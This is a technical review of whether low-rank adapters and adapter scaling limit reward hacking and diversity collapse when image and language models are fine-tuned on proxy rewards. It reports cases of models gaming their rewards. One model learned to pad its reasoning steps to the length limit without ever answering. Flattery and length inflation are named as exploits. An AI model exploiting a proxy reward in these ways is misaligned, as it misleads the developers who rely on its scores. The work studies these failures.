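# Low-rank adapters and adapter scaling as limits on reward hacking

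## Reward fine-tuning, reward hacking and low-rank adapters

Reward fine-tuning adjusts a trained generative model, the base model, so that its outputs score higher on a numerical measure, the reward. Developers use it to make image generators produce pictures that people find more attractive or that match the text prompt more closely, and to make language models give more helpful or accurate answers. Nobody has a formula for attractiveness or helpfulness, so training maximises a stand-in, the proxy reward. Sometimes the proxy rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls, which is called reward hacking or reward over-optimisation.

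Many of these runs freeze the base model's weights and train only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights. Some researchers think this choice itself limits reward hacking. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) hypothesised that an adapter acts as a strong regulariser, a constraint that keeps the model near its starting point, because most of the original weights never change. A user can also run the finished model with its adapter at less than full strength. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) brought this idea into the debate with their DRaFT method, in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*.

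### Proxy rewards for images and text

Three image scorers recur in the experiments, all built on CLIP. CLIP is a pair of neural networks that turn images and captions into vectors, so that an image and a fitting caption get similar vectors.

*LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the simplest of these reward models, the LAION aesthetic predictor. It is a linear model that uses an image's CLIP vector to predict how people would rate the image from 1 to 10. It was trained on ratings of synthetic images, logos and photographs. It does not take the prompt as input, so an attractive picture of the wrong subject can score highly.

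PickScore takes the prompt into account when it scores an image. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app in which users typed a prompt and chose between two generated images. To make PickScore, they fine-tuned CLIP on 583,747 of these examples so that the chosen image's vector lies closer to the prompt's than the rejected image's does. PickScore predicted choices outside the training set with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts on the same pairs and 56.8% for random guessing (the measure gives half credit for some ties).

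Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, built HPSv2 in much the same way, using 798,090 human choices over 433,760 pairs of images. HPSv2 predicted the preferences in their test set with 83.3% accuracy. Its scores differ little between models. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the base model in many of the experiments, scores about 27, and the best of the 2023 models that Wu and colleagues compared scores about 28. A model that gains several points is therefore far outside the range in which they tested HPSv2.

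He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO* that a learned scorer is accurate only within the distribution of its training data, and that optimisation can quickly push a generator outside it. A developer can instead use a rule, such as rewarding an image generator whenever an object detector finds the requested objects or whenever text-reading software can read the requested words. But such a rule covers one attribute and leaves the rest of the picture unscored.

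The counterpart of PickScore for language models is a reward model, usually a language model with an extra output that gives a single number. Developers train it on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. If a task has a definite answer, they can instead use an answer checker, a program that compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution or runs generated code against tests. A checker leaves less room for error than a reward model, but code can still pass every test and fail on an input the tests omit.

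### Reward hacking and diversity collapse

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) clearly demonstrates reward hacking in an artificial set-up. Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and used its labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, peaked and then declined.

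Formal definitions of reward hacking differ in strictness. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as occurring when a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. He and colleagues use a stricter test, under which a proxy is hackable if some model that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the base model did. A run can therefore lose half of its real gains after its peak without meeting this test. Neither definition covers a proxy that keeps rising after real quality has levelled off, but this is already a failure for anyone who relies on the score, and the wider sense of reward hacking includes it.

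Work on images often uses "reward hacking" for a different problem, in which a model's outputs become nearly alike. A better name for this is diversity collapse. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion to maximise the aesthetic score on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The images improved, then converged on nearly the same high-scoring picture, which they called reward hacking. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) use the term in the same way in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. *PAST* (2026) counts both a lack of diversity and a lack of authenticity as reward hacking.

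A proof by Jena and colleagues gives the best reason to distinguish between reward hacking and collapse. They show that if training maximises the expected reward and nothing else limits the model, the optimum puts all probability on the single highest-scoring image, because an average reaches the maximum only if every sample does. They conclude that reward hacking is inevitable and does not come from flaws in the reward. But the proof works for any reward, including one that matches human taste perfectly, so it shows that collapse is inevitable, not hacking. Hacking in the sense of Gao and colleagues requires a gap between the proxy and the real goal. It can also occur without collapse, since a model could produce a great variety of distorted images that all score well.

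### How researchers detect each failure

Researchers usually check for reward hacking with a held-out reward, a score that training does not use. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on one reward at a time and tracked eight scores throughout. Training on HPS, the family of scorers that includes HPSv2, raised HPS and the aesthetic score. But measures of whether the right objects appeared in the right arrangement fell, and PickScore did not rise consistently.

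The choice of held-out reward therefore determines which problems the check can find. Judged by the aesthetic score alone, that run would have looked like a success. Hong and colleagues also assembled 202 pairs of images in which human annotators had marked one image as clean and the other as containing artefacts, such as duplicated limbs or warped objects. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor did so in only 84. If two scorers miss the same flaw, both scores can rise while the images get worse. Human judgement avoids this problem, but its cost keeps most human studies small.

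Diversity has to be measured separately. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes "semantic collapse", in which the content becomes unrecognisable, from diversity collapse. It uses preference scorers to check for semantic collapse and the average distance between pairs of generated images to check for diversity collapse. Another common measure is recall, the share of a reference set of images that have a generated image close to them. However, if fine-tuning gives every picture a painterly style, recall against a set of photographs drops even when the paintings vary as much as the photographs did. Jena and colleagues designed a measure for this case that compares only the spread of the outputs and ignores any overall shift in their appearance.

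Diversity figures mean little without the corresponding reward, because a model that fine-tuning has barely changed will still produce diverse outputs. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) therefore compares the diversity of two training methods at matched levels of reward.

### How training raises the reward

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, a neural network estimates the remaining noise from the current image and the text prompt, and the sampler uses that estimate to compute a slightly cleaner image for the next step. Clark and colleagues used 50 steps. Every step is differentiable, so if the scorer is differentiable too, a developer can use direct reward backpropagation, which means computing how each weight affects the final score and adjusting the weights directly.

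Policy-gradient training needs only the score, not its gradient, so it also works with answer checkers and other rules. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard method for language models in the work of Sun and colleagues, alternates between two phases. First, the current model, called the policy, writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm uses these scores to estimate an advantage for each token (a word or piece of a word), which is how much better the outcome was than the average expected at that point. Then it raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. The objective clips the ratio of new to old probabilities to a narrow band around 1, which discourages large changes on any one batch.

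Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several outputs from the model for the same prompt. It calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, if one of four answers to a maths problem is right and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer then gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. For diffusion models, He and colleagues treat each denoising step as an action and give a reward only for the finished image.

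### KL divergence and the KL penalty

Researchers often want to know how far training has moved a model, whatever it has done to the reward. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a fine-tuned model π and a base model π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over outputs y sampled from π.

The KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the base model is zero when both give every output the same probability, and it grows as the fine-tuned model produces outputs that would have been rare before. Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the divergence that results from drawing n responses from the base model and keeping only the one with the highest score. For 1,000 responses, this is about 5.9.

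A KL penalty subtracts β times this divergence from the reward during training, where β sets the penalty's strength. Diffusion models have no simple formula for the divergence between their distributions of final images, so Jena and colleagues penalise the squared difference between the two models' noise estimates, summed over the sampling steps.

He and colleagues note that under the best solution to the penalised objective, an output's probability is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(proxy reward/β). If two images were equally likely under the base model, their relative probability under this solution depends only on their proxy scores, so the penalty does not stop an image with a spuriously high score from gaining as much probability as one that deserves that score.

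KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of how much a run has optimised. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more of it than picking the best of many samples did. They observe that some changes to a model add divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. They advise against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods.

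### The adapter and its three controls

Most of a neural network's weights sit in large matrices, which multiply the signals passing through each layer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep such a matrix W₀ frozen and train an update to it as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank. Whatever values training gives B and A, their product can change the layer's output along at most r independent directions. A usually starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the base model.

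A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, which *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses, B and A together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many.

The rank is the first of three settings that could plausibly affect reward hacking. The developer chooses it before training, and it limits the form the update can take.

The training multiplier, α/r, applies throughout training. Sun and colleagues, for example, used a rank r of 8 and an α of 64, which gives a multiplier of 8. Hu and colleagues remark that with Adam, a widely used optimiser, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. Comparisons between ranks can therefore mislead. If a developer doubles r and leaves α alone, the multiplier halves, and any difference in results may come from slower learning rather than the higher rank.

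The user applies the adapter scale, s, after training by running the model with weights W₀ + s(α/r)BA, where s = 0 gives the base model and s = 1 the fine-tuned one. Values in between shrink the update without changing its rank. Training can compensate for a small multiplier α/r by learning larger values in B and A, but not for a small s. Clark and colleagues write α for this scale, the letter that Hu and colleagues use for the constant in the multiplier.

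These settings should be compared at a given level of useful improvement, because a setting can reduce reward hacking just by reducing how much the model learns. An adapter at scale zero never hacks its reward, and a run with a tiny learning rate hacks less because it changes the model less. Gao and colleagues met this problem with the KL penalty. In their experiments, the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early, although they caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. A fair comparison uses trade-off curves, which plot the best held-out reward or diversity that a method reaches at each level of proxy reward or KL divergence. An adapter setting protects against hacking only if it raises this curve, since a shorter run can also move the model back along the same curve.

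## What limiting the rank of an update does and does not restrict

It is reasonable to expect a low-rank adapter to limit reward hacking. The original weights stay frozen, and the rank limit leaves training far fewer ways to change the model than full fine-tuning, where every weight is trainable. Sun and colleagues expected an adapter to act as a regulariser for these reasons.

Another reason is weight decay, which many training recipes use to shrink each trainable weight slightly towards zero at every step. In full fine-tuning, this pulls the model's weights towards zero rather than towards their values in the base model. In an adapter, it shrinks B and A, and if BA reaches zero, only the base model remains.

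Freezing the weights gives less protection than it seems to, because the model runs on the sum of the frozen weights and the update, and even a rank-one update can change every entry of that sum. Limiting the rank restricts only the pattern of the changes. In a rank-one update, for example, every row is a multiple of the same row.

Weight decay pulls towards the base model, but it can do so very weakly. AdamW, a common version of Adam, multiplies each weight by 1 minus the learning rate times a decay coefficient at every step. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a coefficient of 0.01, decay shrinks B and A by about 0.1% each over 1,000 steps, and so shrinks BA by about 0.2%. The reward gradient can easily offset that. A much larger coefficient would pull harder, but by limiting the size of the update, whatever its rank.

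### Rank limits directions, not size

To see why the size of an update matters, suppose a model chooses between three responses to one prompt. Its last layer is a matrix W that turns the prompt's vector x into three scores, or logits. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total gives the probabilities. The base logits are 2, 0 and −4, and the third response is the exploit, which the proxy reward scores highly by mistake.

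Now let B be the column (0, 0, 8) and A the row xᵀ/‖x‖², with a training multiplier of 1. Then BA has rank one and BAx is (0, 0, 8), so the update adds 8 to the third logit and leaves the others unchanged.

| Response | Base logit | Base probability | New logit | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 87.9% | 2 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 11.9% | 0 | 1.6% |
| 3 (the exploit) | −4 | 0.2% | 4 | 86.7% |

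The KL divergence from the base model is about 4.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). By the formula Gao and colleagues use, drawing about 370 responses and keeping only the best would produce the same divergence.

Adding 12 instead of 8 would raise the exploit's probability to 99.7%, and the update would still have rank one. For a single prompt, a rank-one update can produce any logits, because B can be any column. So any bound on KL divergence based on rank also requires a limit on the update's size.

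Rank starts to matter when there are several prompts. At another prompt x′, the same update changes the logits by the column B times the number Ax′. If x′ is perpendicular to x, the logits don't change. If x′ points in nearly the same direction as x, the exploit becomes more likely there too. A rank-one update can therefore apply one shift in behaviour to many prompts, strongly to some and weakly to others, but it cannot shift unrelated prompts in unrelated ways. If the prompt vectors are linearly independent, the smallest rank that produces a chosen set of logit changes is the number of linearly independent changes in the set.

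This rule applies to a single layer. A real network has many layers with nonlinear functions between them, so a rank-one adapter in every layer can do more than the example suggests.

### How much information a reward supplies

The main evidence on how high an adapter's rank must be for reinforcement learning comes from *LoRA Without Regret*, an article that John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The article first estimates how much information training supplies. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses, and each token supplies roughly one bit, so a 1,000-token example can supply about 1,000 bits. In policy-gradient training, the model writes the responses itself, and only the reward supplies new information.

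The update from one response is the gradient of the response's log-probability, multiplied by the response's advantage. The gradient depends on the model and the response but not on the reward, so the reward can affect the update only through the advantage, which is a single number. If the advantage can take m values, the update carries at most log₂ m bits of information about the reward. For a checker that marks answers right or wrong, this is about one bit per response.

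In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 responses to each, which gives at most 320,000 bits, or one bit per response. A rank-one adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, has about 3 million parameters. Earlier work that the article cites found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold perhaps 6 million bits. A reward model that gives graded scores supplies more information than a checker does. With 256 possible values for the advantage, each response would supply at most 8 bits, or 2.56 million over the same run, which is still less than the adapter's estimated capacity.

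These comparisons are rough because the storage figure comes from artificial datasets built to contain a known amount of information, and because training may not be able to find the right update even if the adapter has enough capacity to store it.

The one-bit claim is also made only for policy-gradient methods. It does not cover direct reward backpropagation, because there the scorer returns a gradient with a separate value for every number in the image. The bit count is therefore no reason to think a tiny adapter can absorb all the information this kind of training supplies, and a rank limit could restrict image generators trained this way more than it restricts language models.

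### Experiments at rank one

Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, searching for the best learning rate for each. For reinforcement learning, they trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, with correct answers as the reward. They avoided Qwen models in this experiment because Qwen's pre-training data had already improved the models' maths. Rank-one adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on a harder dataset, DeepMath, gave nearly identical learning curves for full fine-tuning and for adapters of different ranks. With either method, the models learned to backtrack and check their own work.

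Others have since found similar results. In Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing these results, a rank-one adapter on the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 matched full fine-tuning's reward over 500 steps, though this was training reward, not a held-out score. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3-8B on the hardest DeepMath problems and got 79.3% accuracy at rank one and 77.3% with full fine-tuning, using the same random seed. Full fine-tuning varied by several points between seeds, so this difference doesn't show that either method is better.

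In that study, accuracy fell from 73.1% at rank 64 to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. Kazakov and Javat used one learning rate and one pass through the data for every rank, and they accept that tuning each rank separately could change where the collapse begins. They describe the collapse as a failure of optimisation, not as reward hacking. With their largest batches, accuracy stayed near its minimum throughout training for adapters of rank 64 and above. Comparing reward hacking across ranks with such a setup would mostly show which runs had trained properly.

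Rank limits how much a model can learn in supervised training. Thinking Machines Lab found that low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind as they ran out of capacity. Adapters with a higher rank fell behind later. So a low rank that appears to restrain a model in supervised training may not restrain it in reinforcement learning, where the adapter has much less information to store.

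Which layers an adapter modifies can matter more than its rank. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, did worse than a rank-128 adapter on only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The two adapters had about the same number of parameters. Attention-only adapters also did worse in reinforcement learning on MATH.

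### Learning rates for adapters

Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for an adapter was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. It estimated the ratio at 9.8 from supervised runs on 14 Llama and Qwen models, but has no adequate theory to explain it. Preliminary evidence suggests the ratio is closer to 15 for runs of under about 100 steps. If a researcher uses the same learning rate for both methods, the adapter may look safer only because it has learned less.

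The best learning rate barely changed with rank. It differed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512, and was somewhat lower at rank one. The training multiplier explains most of this. BA is a sum of r rank-one pieces, and the first training step is expected to change each by the same amount. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the expected first change to the layer is the same at any rank. Thinking Machines Lab found the early learning curves so similar that they suspected a bug. A low rank therefore does not make the early updates smaller, at least under the standard multiplier.

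The multiplier can also hide differences between ranks later on. According to *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023), dividing by r shrinks updates too much at high ranks, which slows learning and makes large adapters perform like small ones. If adapters of rank 8 and rank 256 hack a reward equally, slow learning at the higher rank could be part of the reason.

### Can a small adapter learn an exploit?

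An adapter that can learn a task can probably also learn a simple exploit. Writing longer answers, adding headings and flattering the user, for example, are each a single shift in style that applies to nearly every prompt, the kind of change a rank-one update makes most easily.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that training very few numbers can usefully change a model. Its method, TinyLoRA, takes the strongest directions of each frozen matrix and trains only a short list of numbers that controls how they are recombined. Layers can share the same list. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised training with 13 numbers reached only 83%.

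Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Some of the gain may be even more superficial, since the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K under the different set-up used for their results on harder maths. In that set-up, training 13 numbers still raised average accuracy across six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. The experiments cover only maths, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy.

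In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student report, Gernitis directly tested an exploitable reward. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with GRPO at ranks 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 and with full fine-tuning, using three seeds for each. With one reward, which checked the final answer, the rank-one adapter reached 55.0% accuracy on held-out problems, compared with 55.3% for full fine-tuning and about 37.5% for the base model.

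Another reward used a separate model to score how plausible each reasoning step looked, without access to the right answer. The training method added up the scores of all the steps, so a response with more steps could earn more reward. With a KL penalty active throughout, accuracy rose to between 46% and 51%, then fell to zero by training steps 60 to 80, at every rank and in full fine-tuning. The models had learned to write reasoning steps until they hit the length limit, without ever giving an answer.

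This is the most direct evidence that a rank limit does not prevent a simple exploit, but it comes from one small model and one badly designed reward. Instability also contributed. Before the responses grew long, the advantages spiked to about nine times their normal spread, which Gernitis compares to a ninefold increase in the learning rate. With a more stable reward, a low rank might have delayed the exploit.

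### When an exploit would need a high rank

An exploit would need a high rank if it consisted of many unrelated changes, each tied to its own prompts. Suppose a coding model could cheat its tests only by memorising the expected output for each of 10,000 problems. Even this exploit might fit in a rank-one adapter, which might hold 6 million bits, because the outputs would take only 300,000 bits at 30 bits each. Learning them would be harder, because the model would have to produce each output by chance before the reward could reinforce it. Full fine-tuning faces the same obstacle.

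A rank limit protects against reward hacking only if the exploit needs a higher rank than the behaviour the developer wants. This could happen with a reward model that has many separate blind spots, or an image scorer that has a different spurious pattern for each subject. But if one blind spot is easy to exploit on most prompts, the optimiser will probably find it first.

A low rank might also help by limiting drift. Most of the variation between sampled responses is unrelated to the reward. Morris and colleagues argue that it cancels out over many samples, but any part that does not cancel moves the model without raising the reward. An adapter can drift in fewer directions, so it might reach a given reward at a lower KL divergence. That would improve its trade-off curve, although the model could still learn the exploit.

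### The rank an update uses

The nominal rank r is only a ceiling, and researchers measure how many directions an update really uses through its singular values. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces that act in perpendicular directions, and the singular values are the strengths of the pieces. The stable rank of a matrix M is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value:

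stable rank(M) = ‖M‖²_F / ‖M‖²₂

If a rank-32 update has 32 equal singular values, its stable rank is 32. If one singular value is 10 and the other 31 are 0.5, the stable rank is about 1.08, because nearly all of the update lies along one direction.

Lion, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found something close to the second case in *PoLAR*, where they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with rank-32 adapters. The stable rank of the update was as low as 1.06 in one layer and close to 1 in many others. They regard this as a defect and propose an adapter that spreads the update over more directions. It raised the stable rank in the same layer to 5.49 and improved results on their benchmarks.

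Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping take nearly the opposite view in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on three classification tasks at ranks from 1 up to the full width of the layers. The stable rank of the update grew much more slowly than the nominal rank. Accuracy was good while the stable rank of the adapted weights stayed near the base model's, but accuracy fell beyond a threshold that depended on the task and the model. They conclude that adapters work well because training keeps them effectively low-rank, which acts as a regulariser.

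If these two studies are right, some of the protection comes from how adapters train, so a developer gets it even at high nominal ranks. A low r would also guarantee that the update cannot spread beyond r directions later. But both studies used supervised training and neither measured reward hacking, so they are only indirect evidence. The optimiser also matters. In *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026), AdamW's steps on a rank-128 adapter for GPT-2 Small had a low stable rank, while steps from another optimiser, Muon, used more directions.

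In reinforcement learning, Kazakov and Javat used a related measure, the effective rank, which is based on how evenly the squared singular values are spread. At nominal ranks of 8, 64 and 256, the average effective rank was 4.7, 13.8 and 18.0, so a 32-fold increase in nominal rank increased the number of directions used less than fourfold. Effective rank also did not predict accuracy, since the failed rank-256 run had a higher effective rank than the successful rank-64 run.

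Comparisons between moderate and high ranks are hard to interpret. If adapters of rank 64 and rank 256 hack a reward equally, that may be because their updates have nearly the same number of effective dimensions. Rank-one results are easier to interpret because a rank-one update to a layer has only one direction.

### How adapter and full updates differ

An adapter can also learn a different kind of update than full fine-tuning would. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared weight matrices before and after supervised training by looking at their singular vectors, the directions that go with the singular values. They studied RoBERTa on six classification tasks and LLaMA2-7B on code or maths.

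Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to directions that were already important in the base model, while adapters added strong new directions unlike any of the existing ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. In LLaMA2-7B, they found them at ranks up to 256, but not in a rank-2,048 adapter trained on maths. This suggests that a low-rank update is not simply a more cautious version of a full one, since at low ranks the update departed further from the base model's structure.

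Even so, adapters usually forgot less than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting in RoBERTa as a rise in loss on text like its pre-training data, and in LLaMA2-7B as a fall in scores on unrelated common-sense and science questions. Biderman and colleagues had found earlier that adapters forget less, but their adapters had also learned less. Shuttleworth and colleagues found the same advantage in RoBERTa models that had reached equal accuracy on the new task, so weaker learning was not the whole explanation. In *How Much is Too Much?*, Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on supervised question answering and sometimes beat it, particularly on reasoning tasks at certain ranks.

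The advantage depended on the training settings. At high learning rates, RoBERTa adapters developed more intruder dimensions and forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model. Fixing α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank also made forgetting worse, while accuracy on the new task stayed about the same. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, the models with adapters forgot the earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model, and those with the lowest ranks forgot fastest.

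The intruder dimensions seem to cause some of this forgetting. In a rank-256 adapter for LLaMA2-7B trained on maths, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%.

Results on forgetting are also indirect evidence about reward hacking because they concern prompts unlike the training data, while a reward-trained model can hack on the prompts it trained on. In the three-response example, the update has no effect on prompts whose vectors are perpendicular to x. A test of forgetting on those prompts would find no damage, even though the model now chooses the exploit 87% of the time on its training prompt.

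## Reward hacking through low-rank adapters in image and video models

Experiments on image generators give more direct evidence than the studies of forgetting, because researchers have trained adapters on flawed rewards and inspected the images. They also test the rank limit harder, since direct reward backpropagation supplies much more information than policy-gradient training does.

### How direct reward backpropagation works

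DRaFT, the method of Clark and colleagues, maximises the average reward over prompts c and starting noise x_T:

J(θ) = the average of r(sample(θ, c, x_T), c)

Here θ stands for the adapter's weights, and "sample" for the whole process that turns noise into an image. One training step on Stable Diffusion 1.4 works like this:

1. Draw a prompt and some random noise.
2. Run all 50 denoising steps with the adapter switched on, then decode the result into an image.
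3. Score the image.
4. Work out how the score depends on each pixel, and pass that gradient back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the adapter.
5. Change B and A in the direction that raises the score, leaving all other weights frozen.

The same adapter acts at all 50 denoising steps, so its full gradient is the sum of one contribution from each step. The contribution from an early step passes back through every later step, and each one multiplies it by another matrix of derivatives. Clark and colleagues found that the gradients explode as the chain gets longer.

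DRaFT-K avoids this by keeping only the contributions from the last K steps. It still generates the image in 50 steps, but it treats the partly denoised image K steps from the end as a constant. DRaFT-1 keeps only the last step's contribution.

DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") repeats that last step with fresh noise. It adds a little noise to the finished image, removes it in one step, scores the result and adds the gradient to the total. With two extra noise draws per image, training was about twice as efficient as with DRaFT-1 and needed about 10% more computation.

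ReFL, an earlier method by Xu and colleagues, stops sampling at a random point near the end. It then predicts the finished image in a single step and scores that prediction instead of the image a user would get. The gradient passes only through that step.

Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, introduced AlignProp, which runs the full chain but backpropagates through a random number of steps, from 0 to 50. They randomized the number because backpropagating through every step made the model collapse within two epochs and produce the same image for every prompt.

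The two groups disagree about how many steps to include. Clark and colleagues reached an HPSv2 score of 0.3467 with one step and 0.3033 with all 50. Prabhudesai and colleagues, whose scale is ten times larger, got 2.91 with one step, 3.14 with ten and 3.30 with a random number of steps. Each group compared its variants after a fixed amount of training, so these figures mostly show how quickly each variant raises the proxy reward, not which variant does less damage at a given reward.

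An adapter trained using only the last step's gradient can still do damage at earlier steps, because it runs throughout sampling. Clark and colleagues switched on a DRaFT-1 adapter only for the end of sampling and found that it had to run for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the image substantially. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched their adapter off for ten steps at a time and found that the early steps mainly affect what the picture shows, while the later ones affect fine detail.

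### Why these methods train adapters

The main reason for using adapters was to save memory. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion on one image at a time takes about 20 GB of GPU memory, and that backpropagating through the whole sampling chain would take about 1 TB. Training an adapter with 800,000 weights instead of the model's 800 million halves this to about 500 GB. Gradient checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them, then cuts it to 15 GB.

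Clark and colleagues also wanted to save memory, and they liked being able to rescale and combine finished adapters. They used these settings:

| Setting | Small runs | Large runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter rank | 8 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| Images per step | 4 | 16 |
| Training steps | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The weight decay was meant to pull the model towards its original weights. Its coefficient was ten times the one in the earlier example, but the pull was still mild. With no reward gradient to oppose it, decay would shrink BA by about 15% over a small run, and by only about 7% over a large run because the learning rate falls as training goes on. Clark and colleagues found that weight decay improved their results slightly but was not critical.

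An adapter doesn't necessarily lower the proxy reward either. Prabhudesai and colleagues reached an HPSv2 score of 3.30 with an adapter and 3.09 when they trained the whole denoising network. Full fine-tuning may have scored lower because its learning rate was too high. They used 0.001 for all their experiments, and Thinking Machines Lab's work on language models suggests that full fine-tuning needs a rate about ten times lower than an adapter does.

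### Diversity collapse at rank 8

Stable Diffusion converged on nearly the same picture for 45 animal prompts in runs that used a rank-8 adapter. These runs lasted at most 2,000 steps of four images each, or 8,000 images in total. DDPO, a policy-gradient method, needed 50,000 scored images to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4. Clark and colleagues say that DRaFT maximises the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than such methods. The low rank did little to slow optimisation when the optimiser had the scorer's gradient.

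An adapter trained on a few prompts also changes the output for other prompts. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on the aesthetic score with one set of animals and tested on another. The average score rose from 5.73 to 8.94 for the training animals and from 5.64 to 8.71 for the new ones. Clark and colleagues trained an adapter on HPSv2 with only the 45 animal prompts, and its style carried over to unrelated subjects. This is expected of a low-rank update, which can most easily apply the same shift to many prompts.

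In a longer run on a larger set of prompts, Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on a weighted mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. The resulting model sometimes applied its learned style too broadly, drawing detailed, elaborate pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

They tried two ways of restoring variety. The first was dropout in the aesthetic scorer, which randomly disabled part of the network so that the scorer varied slightly between runs. The images collapsed even at a dropout rate of 0.95. The second was a bonus for differences between images in the same batch. A large bonus made the images differ, but it lowered the aesthetic score and produced overly stylised pictures.

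### What the collapse proof covers

Jena and colleagues proved that unrestricted reward maximisation favours only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. If several images tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is also optimal.

The lemma holds because the average reward is linear in the probabilities. Suppose a model produces two images, scoring 8.0 and 7.9, equally often. The average is 7.95, and moving probability to the first image raises the average until the second has none left. The gap of 0.1 may be far too small for anyone to notice, but the objective has no term that favors keeping the second image. A KL penalty adds such a term. If the base model also produced the two images equally often, the best solution with β = 0.1 would give the first image a probability of about 73% and the second 27%.

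The lemma also explains why dropout failed. Averaging a scorer over all its random dropout patterns gives another fixed scorer, with its own highest-scoring image. The lemma doesn't rule out a bonus for differences within a batch, because that bonus depends on pairs of images, which makes the objective nonlinear in the probabilities. But the two difference measures that Clark and colleagues tried, pixel distance and a learned measure of perceptual similarity, didn't work well.

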